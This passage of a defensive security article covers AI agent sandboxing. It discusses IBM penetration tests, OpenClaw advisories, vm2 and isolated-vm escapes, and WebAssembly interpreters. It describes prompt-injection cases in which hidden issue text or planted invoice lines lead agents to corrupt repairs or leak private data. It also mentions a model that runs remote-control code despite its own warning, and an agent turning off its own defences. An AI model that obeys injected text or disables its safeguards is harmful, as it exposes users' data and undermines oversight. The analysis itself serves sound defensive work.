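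This is partly because a protocol has limited control over the programs that use it. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* cites the specification's statement that MCP cannot enforce consent or tool safety at the protocol level. But Delimarsky's proposal shows that the project can set binding rules for what clients display. A similar rule could require clients to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes. Willison advises developers to treat the specification's existing recommendations on user confirmation as requirements.

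## IBM's penetration tests of two proprietary agent products

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM security researchers carried out in 2025. In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The developers of one of the products relied on users to confirm sensitive operations, which only helps if users can tell what the agent is about to do.

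The testers managed to run commands of their choice on the servers behind both agents. Earlier research had mostly studied open-source agents, and proprietary ones might be expected to have fewer or subtler flaws because of company coding standards and formal reviews. When the testers asked what security measures had been in place, the developers pointed to user approval, a filter on commands and their existing cloud infrastructure.

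Two tests can't show how common such flaws are. Eykholt and colleagues don't name the products, say how they chose them or report how often each attack succeeded. They disclosed the flaws to the people responsible but don't report any fixes. The tests are still evidence that serious flaws can remain after a company's formal review.

### An assistant that resolves GitHub issues

One of the products was an assistant that handles issues on GitHub, a website where developers keep code in repositories. An issue is a bug report or request, and outsiders can usually open one on a public repository. The assistant works in two stages, localisation and editing.

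1. A developer puts one of the assistant's tags on an issue.
2. In the localisation stage, one or more agents receive the issue, all its comments and a copy of the repository. They look for the faulty code and describe a repair in words, such as adding a check for a missing value on a particular line.
3. A judge picks one of the answers, either by majority vote or by asking a model, and the assistant posts it as a comment.
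4. If the developer has enabled editing and adds an editing tag, agents turn the description into code changes and a model picks the best version.
5. The assistant posts the changes as a comment or opens a pull request for a developer to review.

The testers considered two kinds of attacker, a contributor and an owner. A contributor can read the code and open issues, but can't change the repository and needs an owner to add the tag. An owner can also change the code.

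The testers had the assistant's source code, a diagram of its infrastructure and a separate copy to attack. They write that this inside knowledge only saved time, because a determined attacker could learn much the same from the assistant's behaviour. The assistant posted detailed comments even when a prompt injection failed, and attackers could practise on repositories of their own before targeting a more valuable one.

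A contributor could corrupt a repair with a false bug report. The assistant compared the error message in the issue with the code instead of reproducing the bug, and when the two didn't match, it often treated the issue as correct. An attacker could therefore report an error that didn't exist and tell the assistant to edit its copy of the code to match. The original repository stayed the same, but the assistant based its proposed repair on the altered copy.

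### What a developer approves by adding a tag

The assistant's developers say that users who tag an issue are "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." Eykholt and colleagues reply that this assumes users understand what the agent may do and can spot malicious instructions, which users can't do if the page doesn't display them.

GitHub issues use Markdown, which marks headings, bold words and links with ordinary characters. GitHub converts this text into a formatted page. A link has a label, which readers see, and a target, which they normally don't. If the label is empty, the page shows only blank space, but the rest of the link remains in the original text, which the assistant read. A developer could read all the visible text of an issue, find nothing wrong and add the tag, and the assistant would receive instructions the developer had never seen.

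Researchers found a similar weakness in GitHub Copilot. The Hacker News (2026) reports that hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could give an attacker control of Copilot in Codespaces, GitHub's online coding environment. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

GitHub also has an agent that resolves issues. In *How GitHub's agentic security principles make our AI agents as secure*, Zhade (2025) states a rule that maintainers must be able to see everything that guides the agent, so GitHub tries to remove invisible characters and hidden HTML before passing text to it. GitHub's documentation adds that only people with write access can start the agent, and that it never receives comments from anyone else. The filter still matters because an outsider can write the issue that a maintainer assigns to the agent. Neither source mentions empty links. A more general solution would be to give the agent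 only the text that the page displays.

Even when all the text is visible, the tag can't serve as informed approval because the agent hasn't chosen its commands yet. The clerk in the invoice example likewise approved the task before the agent had written its second program. A developer who reviews the pull request is better informed because it shows the exact changes, but by then the assistant has already run its commands on the server.

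Asking the user to approve every command would solve the timing problem, but people might soon approve without reading, as with frequent changes to tool definitions. To avoid this, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends letting the agent work freely inside a sandbox and asking the user only when an action would break the sandbox's normal rules. It also recommends asking again each time, since an attacker could otherwise reuse an earlier approval. Approval is probably most useful as an occasional question about one specific action.

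### Permitted commands that start other commands

The issue assistant had a terminal tool, which let the model run commands on the server under three restrictions.

- The command had to be on an allowlist. The developers compiled it from commands that agents often used in benchmark tests, and left out those they considered dangerous, such as the command for deleting files.
- For some permitted commands, the tool banned certain options. An option is a setting that changes what a command does.
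- The tool rejected the symbols that redirect a command's input or output, for example into a file.

The developers regarded this pattern matching as a safeguard. Eykholt and colleagues reply that fixed patterns are poorly suited to a system that composes new commands as it works, partly because many ordinary commands can start other commands. A file-search program may be able to run a second program on each file it finds, and a text editor may be able to pass a line of text to the operating system as a command. These features, which people have used for decades, let a permitted program start a forbidden one.

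The assistant's developers had banned one such option in a file-search program but missed another that did much the same. They had also missed a comparable feature in a text editor. An attacker with an owner's access didn't need either, because an owner could put a script in the repository and tell the assistant to run it.

Semantic Kernel's repaired filter also uses an allowlist, but each kind of syntax it allows, such as a comparison, does one small thing. The terminal tool's allowlist contained whole programs, some with small languages of their own. The benchmark tests were also a questionable basis for that list, because they show which commands are useful to an agent but not which are harmless.

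Eykholt and colleagues describe the filter inconsistently. When they introduce the tool, they write that it checked permitted commands for banned options. Later they write that it skipped the list of banned items whenever a command matched the allowlist, so an attacker could append a forbidden command to a permitted one. If the later description is right, part of the problem was a simple programming error, but fixing it would not have blocked the options that the developers had overlooked.

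A permitted command can also do harm without starting another command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from several companies and universities, describes a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running one that tests network connections. That command looks up the address it is given, and a prompt injection could use the lookup to send out a secret key.

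NVIDIA recommends leaving enforcement to the operating system, whose limits also cover any process that a permitted command starts. It considers command lists mostly redundant once those limits are in place, though still useful if the sandbox is misconfigured.

### A platform where users write the tools

The other product was a platform for building chatbot agents. A user could give an agent ready-made tools, test it in a chat window and publish it at a public web address. The testers assumed the attacker was an ordinary user of the platform, and tested whether that user could get beyond the agent and into the platform's own systems. Anyone could build a deliberately harmful agent there, but the testers did not count that as a flaw.

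The platform offered two ways to run Python on its servers. One was an interpreter for code that the model wrote. When the testers asked for a program that would give them remote control of the container, the model output a warning that the code might be unsafe, but wrote and ran it anyway.

The other was a custom tool builder, where the user supplied an input schema and a Python implementation. Whenever someone called the tool, the platform ran this code on its own servers, whereas a remote MCP tool's code stays with its provider.

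The tool builder had a debug interface that let users run a tool with any arguments, so developers could check that it worked before giving it to an agent. The platform took the Python code and the arguments directly from the user and ran them without calling the model, so making the model more likely to refuse requests would not have protected this path. Even in a finished agent, the model normally receives only a tool's definition, not the Python code behind it.

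The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the platform as a playground and expected users to add safeguards before putting their agents into production. Even if those safeguards protect an agent from its visitors, they can't protect the platform from the user who writes the tools.

### Containers without tight limits

Both products ran their code in containers. The developers thought the surrounding cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it had already hosted other applications. The infrastructure also included monitoring to detect unusual behaviour.

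Eykholt and colleagues reply that an agent, unlike those applications, runs new code in response to outside input. They compare it to an insider whom an attacker can control. The monitoring missed the attacks because the agents' actions came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. The systems also didn't always log the agents' intermediate steps, which would have made it harder to find out why an agent misbehaved.

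The platform's container lacked four protections.

| Missing protection | What the testers found | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound traffic | Code could contact any outside address | An attacker can control the container remotely and send data out |
| Tight filtering of system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel | Minimal filtering, and access to sensitive resources on the host | Code has more ways to attack the host |
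| Removal of sensitive files and settings | Root certificates, addresses of internal services and system metadata | An attacker can find further targets |
| Deletion of data between sessions | Files that survived from one container to the next | One user might read what another left behind |

Root certificates are usually public, so the internal addresses and metadata were probably more useful to an attacker.

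The issue assistant's container had similar weaknesses. The testers connected from inside it to their own machine and reached cloud storage that held copies of the repositories using the assistant. A malicious issue in one repository could therefore expose code from others.

The leftover files on the platform created a risk even without an attack. If an agent saves a customer list while preparing a report, the next user's code might find it. The testers describe this as a risk and do not report reading another customer's data. Someone could also leave a harmful file for a later session to open, if that session can access the same storage.

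NVIDIA suggests rebuilding the sandbox on a schedule, such as once a week for a virtual machine, as an alternative to isolating each execution. A weekly rebuild may suit a developer who works alone, but on a shared platform two strangers might use the same storage within minutes of each other. Disposable sandboxes for each session avoid this, but the platform must start a new environment each time and copy any files the user wants to keep.

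### Has agent security improved since the tests?

Eykholt and colleagues reviewed the February 2026 code of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people contact through messaging apps. They chose it because companies often copy or adapt such projects for their own agents. OpenClaw is therefore a reasonable indication of current practice, but the review can't show whether the two tested products, or proprietary agents in general, have become safer.

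They found that OpenClaw had more layers of defence than the tested products, including allowlists of people who may give it instructions, containers for its tools and scans of add-ons for malicious code. Its developers had also claimed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has certain properties, for several parts. However, the repository with that work had since disappeared, so nobody could check the claim. The rules for tools also existed at several levels with a complicated order of precedence, so users could easily weaken a protection by mistake.

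OpenClaw's main session also ran outside the sandbox by default, with the full permissions of the user's account. In theory, a prompt injection could make the agent change its own settings or code and turn off its defences. Eykholt and colleagues see this as an inherent result of letting an agent act as the user. That seems too pessimistic, since an agent can do a lot for its user without being able to change its own settings, and NVIDIA recommends blocking those changes.

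OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* states that sandboxing is off by default, so the containers help only users who turn it on. A container has no network access unless the user allows it, but all of an agent's sessions share one container by default, so files can pass between them. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a short summary of a press report, suggests that version 2.0 also left its sandbox for untrusted code off by default.

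A larger study supports the finding that the same weaknesses recur. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 77 concerned the command filter. The researchers attribute the bypasses to the assumption that a command's text reveals what it will do, which also failed in IBM's issue assistant. Another 39 advisories concerned the container boundary, where the strength of the isolation depended on how the container software was configured. The totals partly reflect how many researchers were examining a suddenly popular project.

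Four more OpenClaw flaws followed in May. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) describes two time-of-check to time-of-use flaws in a sandbox, an incomplete list of forbidden inputs, and a service that accepted any caller's claim to be the owner without verifying it. OpenClaw fixed all four in version 2026.4.22.

Eykholt and colleagues conclude that many agent vulnerabilities belong to classes also found in earlier computer systems. The position paper with the Claude Code example supports a similar view with eleven real attacks. In all of them, information could flow somewhere it shouldn't, and in most, the agent had more privileges than it needed. Suwansathit and colleagues partly disagree, arguing that traditional descriptions of computer attacks have no equivalent to manipulating the text a model reasons from. However, only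 11 of the 470 advisories fell mainly in that area.

These views are compatible. Prompt injection is a fairly new way to get a harmful command into a system, but the weak filters, excessive privileges and leftover files that make the command dangerous are old problems. But the old remedies need some adaptation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can request suitable permissions in advance, whereas an agent's permissions have to change with each task.

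Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call, because they don't expect every developer to become an expert in sandboxing. That would remove much of the work, but a sandbox can still go unused. OpenClaw's built-in sandbox, for example, protects only the users who turn it on.

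## vm2 and isolated-vm: two ways to confine JavaScript inside one process

The IBM researchers want sandboxes that developers can add to an agent with a simple call. Two open-source libraries, vm2 and isolated-vm, have offered this to JavaScript developers for years. Both run an untrusted program (the guest) inside the same Node.js process as the application that uses it (the host). With vm2, guest and host share one instance of the JavaScript engine, and the library puts wrappers around their objects. isolated-vm gives each guest its own engine instance.

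### Why run the guest in the same process?

The n8n expression that lowercases an email address does very little work, and a workflow may contain dozens like it. If the server started a container for each one, it would spend nearly all its time starting them. vm2's documentation rates separate engine instances as fast, separate processes as medium and containers or virtual machines as slow, though it gives no measurements. Running many guests in one process also saves the memory needed to give each its own container or virtual machine.

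Running the guest in the host's process also makes it easier to exchange data. Processes normally have separate memory, so to pass a customer record to another process, the host has to convert it into bytes and send it, and the other process has to rebuild it. Within one process, the host can give the guest a function to call, and the guest gets the answer immediately. This suits agents in which the model writes a program that calls many tools in turn.

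The drawback, as with PandasAI, is that a guest that escapes is already in the host process.

### vm2: wrappers around shared objects

vm2 uses a module of Node.js that creates a new context, an environment with its own global variables and built-in objects. The context still belongs to the same engine instance, and its objects are in the same heap, the region of memory where the engine keeps nearly everything a program creates. An object in the guest's context can therefore hold a link to an object in the host's.

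vm2 tries to intercept every such link with a proxy, a JavaScript object that stands in front of another object and runs a function whenever code reads, changes or calls it. Suppose the host gives the guest a customer record.

1. vm2 wraps the record in a proxy and gives the guest only the proxy.
2. The guest reads the customer's email address. This is plain text, so the proxy passes it on unchanged.
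3. The guest reads the customer's list of orders. The list is another object, so vm2 wraps it in a new proxy before the guest gets it.

The wrapping has to work every time. An ordinary JavaScript object is linked to the function that constructs objects of its kind, and from there a program can reach `Function`, a built-in that turns text into a working function. *Heaps of Built-in's* (Haynes, 2026) explains that a guest with the host's copy of `Function` can write new code that runs on the host's side of the boundary. The contents of a leaked object therefore hardly matter, and an unwrapped error message can be as useful to an attacker as a database connection.

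Each context has its own set of built-in objects, according to isolated-vm's documentation, so Haynes simplifies in writing that guest and host also share one set. The explanation of why vm2 fails still holds, because both sets are in the same heap and guest code can reach the host's set through a leaked host object.

vm2 can wrap the objects that the host hands over on purpose, but the engine also creates objects by itself, such as errors and promises. A promise is an object that stands for a result that isn't ready yet. vm2 gave guests its own version of promises and checked the functions attached to them. JavaScript's asynchronous functions, however, return the engine's standard promises, and vm2 did not check those properly. The Hacker News' *Critical vm2 Node.js Flaw Allows Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes how this let guests escape (CVE-2026-22709).

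GitLab's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026) records another escape through promises, in which a guest received an error object from the host. The escape works only in engines with JSPI, which connects promises to WebAssembly, a binary format for programs. New engine features can therefore create escapes from vm2 even if vm2 itself doesn't change.

### More than twenty escapes and a revival

Staicu (2026), in *GHSA-864f-rcv7-6rh4*, counts more than twenty documented escapes from vm2. After one of them, in July 2023, vm2's maintainer, Patrik Simek, announced the end of the project. Snyk lists no releases between May 2023 and 24 October 2025, when Simek revived vm2 with version 3.10.0. According to CNews' *В библиотеке vm2 снова нашли лазейку для выхода из «песочницы»* (2026), a Russian news report, this version fixed every flaw known at the time. CNews also reports up to a million downloads a week over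 the previous year, so many developers had kept using vm2 after Simek ended the project. Staicu and Haynes still call vm2 deprecated, but the project now describes its current versions as actively maintained.

More flaws soon followed.

| Flaws made public in 2026 | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22709 | vm2 did not properly check functions attached to standard promises | 3.10.2, after a partial fix in 3.10.1 |
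| Twelve flaws reported together in May | Guests got out through errors, promises and other objects, or loaded forbidden modules | 3.10.5 to 3.11.2, depending on the flaw |
| CVE-2026-44003 | vm2 skipped a check of the guest's code | 3.11.0 |
| CVE-2026-100721 | The part that controls outside modules let guests load modules they should not have | 3.12.2 |

The Hacker News' *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists the twelve flaws, with severity scores from 9.1 to 10. One bypassed a 2023 fix. Another let guest code load built-in modules that the host had excluded, including the one that starts other programs.

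According to GCVE (2026), CVE-2026-44003 arose because vm2, to save time, skipped its usual analysis of the guest code's syntax tree if the code contained none of three keywords. A guest could then read an internal variable that gave access to vm2's own security functions. GitLab's *GHSA-2cm2-m3w5-gp2f* (2026) reports that an earlier repair involving the same variable was incomplete, and lists 3.11.2 as the fixed version. In August, OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) recorded another escape, rated critical, the highest severity category. On 27 September, OffSeq published *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (2026).

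Some developers also made their applications vulnerable by copying an example from vm2's instructions. GitLab's *Critical remote code execution in vm2, a widely used Node.js sandbox library* describes a setting that lets guest code load modules from the application's folder. The folder normally contains vm2 itself, and by default vm2 loaded such modules on the host's side, outside the sandbox. Version 3.11.7 blocks the attack GitLab reported, but developers still have to narrow the permitted folder and configure vm2 to load modules inside the sandbox.

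vm2's repairs, like those to n8n's old sanitiser, close one known route at a time. Simek acknowledges this in vm2's documentation, which predicts further escapes and recommends stronger isolation for completely untrusted code. It considers vm2 suitable for relatively trusted code, such as plugins from vetted authors, if developers add other layers of protection. A program that a model writes after reading a stranger's invoice doesn't meet that description.

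### isolated-vm: a separate engine instance for each guest

isolated-vm gives each guest its own V8 isolate, with a separate heap and separate built-in objects. A guest can follow links from object to object for as long as it likes and will find only its own objects. Its copy of `Function` creates code that runs in its own isolate. The guest also starts without functions for reading files or contacting other machines, unless the host supplies them.

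Because the heaps are separate, values have to cross the boundary in one of several ways.

- Numbers and strings can cross directly.
- For more complicated data, a tool called `ExternalCopy` turns the data into a form outside both heaps and rebuilds it on the other side.
- A `Callback` gives the guest a plain function that runs on the host. The library copies its arguments and results.
- A `Reference` gives the guest a handle to a value that stays in the host. The guest can use it to read the value, change it or, if it is a function, call it.

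In the email example, the host could pass the address in as a string and get a string back. An agent's program usually has to call tools as well, and each tool the host offers adds traffic across the boundary.

Staicu lists several products besides n8n that use isolated-vm.

| Product | What it runs in an isolate |
|---|---|
| Mastra, a framework for agents | Programs that a model writes to coordinate tools |
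| Sim.ai, a platform for building agents | Code that users or models write for workflow steps |
| Activepieces, an automation platform | JavaScript in its automation steps |
| Budibase, a builder for internal business tools | Users' formulas, scripts and automation steps |
| Directus, a data platform | Scripts in automated workflows |
| Rocket.Chat, a messaging platform | Scripts that connect it to other services |

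Budibase and Directus moved from vm2 to isolated-vm, and the record before August 2026 supports their choice. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Isolated-Vm package* had only two entries, from 2021 and 2022, although isolated-vm has more than a million downloads a week. Both concerned things that the host could wrongly share with a guest or accept from a user. Researchers may still have examined isolated-vm less closely than vm2, whose long list of escapes made it an obvious target.

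### A list that could change between two readings

Staicu's team at the security company Endor Labs found the isolated-vm flaw GHSA-864f-rcv7-6rh4 in `ExternalCopy`. Copying a large block of bytes takes time, so the tool accepts a list of blocks whose memory it should transfer to the other side instead of copying.

1. It read every item in the list and checked that it was a block of bytes.
2. It read every item again and handed over its memory, without another check.

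This is safe if the list stays the same between the check and the handover. But in JavaScript, a list item can be a getter, a function that the engine runs each time code reads the item. A guest could write a getter that returned a real block of bytes during the check and something else during the handover.

`ExternalCopy` is written in C++, which lets a program treat any value as a memory address. When the guest supplied a number instead of a block of bytes, the library used the number as an address and accessed that location in the host's memory.

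The flaw is a check-to-use gap, as when someone swaps an invoice after the agent has listed the folder. That attacker has to time the swap correctly. The attack on isolated-vm did not depend on timing, because the library itself ran the guest's function both times it read the value.

Normally only the host can create an `ExternalCopy`. Staicu's team found that a guest with a single `Reference`, even to a harmless value, could use it to obtain the tool and supply a list of its own. They used this first to crash the host process and then to make it call a system function of their choice, so a guest could take control of what the host did next. Staicu describes this as a path towards running arbitrary code on the host and has withheld the complete attack. Endor Labs' *GHSA-864f-rcv7-6rh4* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

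Staicu does not report testing the attack on any of the products in the table. Whether they were vulnerable depends on what each one shares with its guests. Directus, for example, limits its isolate to passing values in and out.

### Stopping guest code during the copy

isolated-vm's maintainer, Marcel Laverdet, fixed the flaw in versions 7.0.1 and 6.2.0. The repaired library forbids all JavaScript from running while it makes a copy. A getter then can't run, so the guest can't change its answer. Staicu says that the repair also closes a way around the time limit on guests.

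Laverdet could have closed the gap in this list with a smaller change, such as reading each item once and using the result for both the check and the handover. The broader repair also covers proxies and other features that might let a guest's code run during a copy, including in places where nobody has yet found a flaw.

vm2's developers had adopted a similar principle in May 2026, after an escape through a list that vm2 used internally. They made it a rule that the lists in vm2's own boundary code must not cause the guest's code to run. GitLab's *GHSA-q3fm-4wcw-g57x* (2026) shows that another part of vm2 broke this rule. When vm2 prepared an error report, it added each line to a list in a way that could run a function the guest had planted, and the function could read or intercept the line. In vm2, programmers have to follow the rule each time they write to a list. In isolated-vm, the V8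 engine enforces the ban throughout the copy, so it also covers mistakes that a programmer doesn't notice.

### Did the isolate hold?

Staicu's main conclusion is that V8's isolation "held" and that the code carrying values across it failed. This conclusion is convenient, because Endor Labs sells tools for finding vulnerable components and Staicu has published academic research on weaknesses at sandbox boundaries. But the technical evidence supports it. The faulty code was in isolated-vm, and Laverdet could fix it without changing V8. The maintainer's advisory, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Critical Isolated-vm Vulnerability Leads to RCE on Host*, also matches Staicu's account of the conditions for the attack, stating that anyone who runs untrusted code and shares "even one Reference" with it is affected.

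In isolated-vm, the host and guest isolates run in the same process. Their separate heaps stop JavaScript from following a reference into the host, but they can't stop faulty C++ code that has access to the whole process. Staicu calls the isolate a boundary enforced partly by the operating system, which is misleading for isolated-vm because an operating system doesn't separate isolates within a single process.

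Staicu also compares isolates to how the Chrome browser separates tabs. Haynes, writing for the same company, concedes that Chrome mostly relies on separate processes and uses isolates within them. Cloudflare, which runs many customers' programs in isolates, adds further protections. healeycodes' *Sandboxing JavaScript Code*, a developer's blog post, mentions restrictions on timers and separate processes for some programs.

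An isolate can also fail because of a flaw in V8 itself. The August flaw was not in V8, but a future one might be. According to isolated-vm's documentation, developers should install Node.js updates that affect V8, and each long-term version of Node.js has usually had three to five of them.

These are reasons to add protection around isolated-vm, but vm2 is still the weaker choice. An attacker on vm2 can look for any of the many links between JavaScript objects. With isolated-vm, the attacker needs a fault in the engine or in the comparatively small amount of code that copies values. Developers can inspect that code closely, and a fix like Laverdet's can remove a group of possible faults. Staicu also considers isolated-vm the best option available for this purpose.

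### What never to hand to a guest

Before the August flaw, isolated-vm's documentation already warned developers not to give untrusted code any of the library's own objects, including a `Reference` or an `ExternalCopy`, because an attacker could usually use one to take complete control of the process. Following this advice would have blocked the route that Staicu's team used.

Staicu, however, calls `Reference` the standard way to give a guest access to anything in the host. Developers may have thought this was safe because of an earlier fix. GCVE's *GHSA-mmhj-4w6j-76h7* (2021) records that version 4.0.0 stopped references from following an object's links to its built-ins by default, and from running getters or proxies. The documentation also says that references with one unsafe option should never be given to untrusted code, which could suggest that other references can be. It would be clearer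 to say that no guest should ever receive a reference.

Most hosts can use a `Callback` instead, which the documentation describes as easier and potentially safer. An agent could offer its exchange-rate tool as a function that takes a currency and a date and returns a number. The guest never receives a handle to the host object behind the function. The host still has to check the arguments, because a file path can be unsafe even when it is passed safely.

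Developers should also refuse saved compiled code and snapshots from guests and users. V8 can save compiled code and load it later to avoid recompiling it. According to NVD's *CVE-2022-39266 Detail*, an attacker who supplied such saved data could get past the sandbox and run code in the host. Version 4.3.7 of isolated-vm addressed this with a warning in the documentation, so developers still have to keep untrusted data out of this feature. The documentation gives a similar warning about snapshots, which save an isolate's starting state and contain compiled machine code.

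Even with these precautions, the documentation recommends running isolated-vm in a different process from other critical parts of the application. One reason is that V8 can't recover cleanly when it runs out of memory, and a badly written or hostile guest can crash the whole process. isolated-vm lets the host set a memory limit, but a determined attacker may use two or three times that amount before the library stops the program. Laverdet would like to build separate processes into isolated-vm but has no plans to do so. The library is in maintenance mode, so it gets repairs and support for new versions of Node.js but few new features.

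A separate process also limits what an attacker gains from a flaw like the one in August, if the process doesn't hold the application's credentials and, unlike n8n's internal task runners, has fewer permissions than the main application. For applications that must withstand highly skilled attackers, the documentation recommends a design similar to Chrome's, with up-to-date kernels and possibly a container around the process.

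This loses some of the speed advantage of in-process sandboxes, but the host can keep one process running and create isolates inside it as needed, rather than start a new process for every expression. Guests from different customers would then share that process, so a platform that serves strangers may need a separate process for each customer.

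## Interpreters that give generated code no access by default

LangChain, a company that makes open-source tools for building agents, starts model-written programs with no outside access, much as isolated-vm does with its guests. *Running Untrusted Agent Code Without a Sandbox* (Lovell, 2026) describes the company's interpreter, which at first can only compute. A program can define variables, run loops and sort lists, but it can't open a file. The developer then gives it chosen functions, each of which is a capability, a specific power that code has only if it is granted.

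Lovell contrasts this with a "computer-shaped" sandbox, which starts with a file system, a shell and installed software. Its developer has to remove powers and may miss one. On the platform IBM tested, for example, nobody had limited the container's outbound connections. Leaving a function off an interpreter's list, or off Semantic Kernel's allowlist, only breaks legitimate programs that need it.

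The post's title is a little misleading, because LangChain's interpreter does run inside a sandbox. That sandbox is WebAssembly.

### Instructions that can't open a file

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a compact format for programs whose instructions are simple, such as adding two numbers or storing a value in memory. W3C's *WebAssembly Core Specification* (2021) defines it as a safe, portable, low-level code format. Browsers have supported it since 2017. A compiler turns source code into a Wasm file, called a module, and a program called a runtime executes it. LangChain uses Wasmtime, a runtime that works outside browsers.

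A module keeps its data in linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from zero. When it reads byte 5,000, the runtime fetches byte 5,000 of that block, or stops the module if the block ends before that. No number refers to anything in the host's memory, so the module can't read a password there or follow a leaked reference to the host, as vm2's guests could.

WebAssembly has no instructions for opening a file or contacting another machine. The WebAssembly project specifies no system calls, only a way for a module to import functions that the host chooses to provide. When a module calls one, the host's code performs the operation and returns the result.

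Many runtimes offer a standard set of these functions, called WASI, for working with files and similar tasks. WASI's documentation contrasts it with Linux and Windows, where a program normally inherits all the powers of the user who started it. In the first version of WASI, the host opens particular folders before the module starts, and the module can't request access to others.

### Putting a whole interpreter inside

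C and Rust programs compile directly to Wasm. Python and JavaScript are harder because their programs can run a string of text as code, so they need an interpreter at runtime. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) explains the usual solution of compiling the interpreter itself to Wasm. The interpreter then reads the model's program as text. A program that exploits a bug in the interpreter still can't escape the Wasm module's linear memory.

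LangChain uses QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine written in C. At first it ran QuickJS in the same memory as the host's Python process, and an earlier version of the *quickjs-rs* page on PyPI warned that the library was "not a host-memory isolation boundary". Even then, programs had no functions for files or the network, but a bug in QuickJS could have exposed the host. LangChain's *quickjs-rs 0.2.5* (2026) describes the version that runs in Wasm, where the remaining danger to the host's memory would be a flaw in Wasmtime. LangChain still recommends adding a separate process or container for hostile programs from several customers.

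Willison wanted to run model-written Python in Datasette, a tool for exploring databases. The resulting package uses MicroPython, a small version of Python for simple devices, and fits into a 362 KB module. It limits memory and "fuel", the number of instructions the module can run before Wasmtime stops it. The default is 20 million, though Willison isn't confident that this is the right number.

Coding agents wrote much of the package, and Willison doesn't recommend it to anyone unwilling to take "a significant risk". He also had a model try to break out, and it has failed so far. That is mildly reassuring but can't replace a review by specialists.

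NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* moves the program from the server to the user's browser. The model writes code for a chart, the server puts it in a web page, and the browser runs it with Pyodide, which is standard Python compiled to Wasm. A harmful program then can't reach the server's files or another user's session, and the server has less computing to do.

The user's own session may still need protection. *Comparison to Alternatives*, published by Pydantic, which makes a competing interpreter, points out that Python code in Pyodide can run any JavaScript in the surrounding environment. In a browser, a harmful chart program could probably do whatever the page's own scripts can, including sending requests under the user's login. Serving the chart from a separate web address, in its own frame, would reduce this risk.

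### A log of the folders each run could change

Monperrus's prototype coding agent does not use an interpreter. The model has no shell, so it writes Rust, compiles it to Wasm and runs it in Wasmtime. If a program needs files, the model has to name the folders in its request to run the program. The agent logs that request, so the log records which folders the program was given. Monperrus notes that the log of an agent with a shell contains only the command, which might have changed any file.

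The log records which folders a program could have changed, but not which files it did change. The model chooses the folders, so a prompt injection could make it request access to too many. Monperrus suggests that a supervising program reject any folder outside the task's workspace, which it can do without analyzing the Rust code. The supervisor would also have to check the agent's ordinary file-editing tools, because they work outside Wasm.

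This agent's default fuel budget is 20 billion instructions, a thousand times Willison's. Unlike a time limit, fuel stops the same program at the same point whether the machine is busy or idle. A program that runs out of fuel between two file updates leaves the second undone, so Monperrus's claim that stopping this way leaves nothing half done is true only of single instructions.

### An agent with two functions

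Suppose the accounts clerk asks an agent to find overdue invoices and draft an email about them to a manager. The developer gives the interpreter two functions: `readInvoices`, which returns the text of every invoice in the folder, and `draftEmail`, which saves a draft in the clerk's mailbox. With LangChain's interpreter, which *Give Your Agents an Interpreter* (Lovell, 2026) describes in more detail, the task would go like this.

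1. The model writes a short JavaScript program and submits it.
2. QuickJS runs the program until it calls `readInvoices`.
3. The host reads the folder and passes the invoices to the program.
4. The program picks out the overdue ones, adds them up and calls `draftEmail`.
5. The host saves the draft.
6. The program's final value, perhaps just the total, goes back to the model.

Here the invoices stay in the interpreter unless the program returns them, whereas ordinary tool calls would have put them all into the model's input at step 3. In LangChain's early tests, this way of calling tools used up to 35% fewer tokens on some tasks. It also often keeps a line planted in an invoice from reaching the model.

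Because the program starts with no access outside the interpreter, the developer can list everything the program can do there. The limits below are the defaults in LangChain's *Interpreters*.

- It can read every invoice that `readInvoices` returns.
- It can save drafts to any recipient with any text. It can make up to 256 function calls in a run.
- It can return a result, error messages and log output to the model, with a limit of 4,000 characters on the text.
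- It can use 64 MB of memory and run for five seconds.
- It can leave variables behind for the agent's next program.

By default, LangChain lets interpreter code start the agent's subagents, which are helper agents that take on parts of a task. Unless the developer turns this off, the list also has to include whatever those subagents can do.

Nobody could write such a list for a PandasAI program in the host process. But even a short list can allow data to leak. For example, one supplier's invoice might have an unusual layout, so the program returns its text for the model to work out the due date. That text could include an instruction to send the other suppliers' prices to an address the supplier controls. If the model follows the instruction, its next program calls `readInvoices`, collects the prices and calls `draftEmail` with that address.

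Both functions work as their developer intended, and the program never leaves the sandbox. The prices still leave the company if the clerk sends the draft without noticing them. A function that sent emails directly would already have sent the prices out.

*Your Agent Has Two Untrusted Inputs* (Crosley, 2026) recounts a real demonstration of the same problem. A developer asked an assistant to review the open issues in a GitHub project, and one issue contained hidden instructions. The assistant used the developer's access to read private repositories and copied their contents into a public pull request. It had permission to take every step. *Agent security in the enterprise* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

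Crosley calls a code sandbox irrelevant to that attack. This is true of the memory boundary, but the choice of functions matters, because an assistant that could read only the public project could not have leaked private code.

### Meta's rule of two

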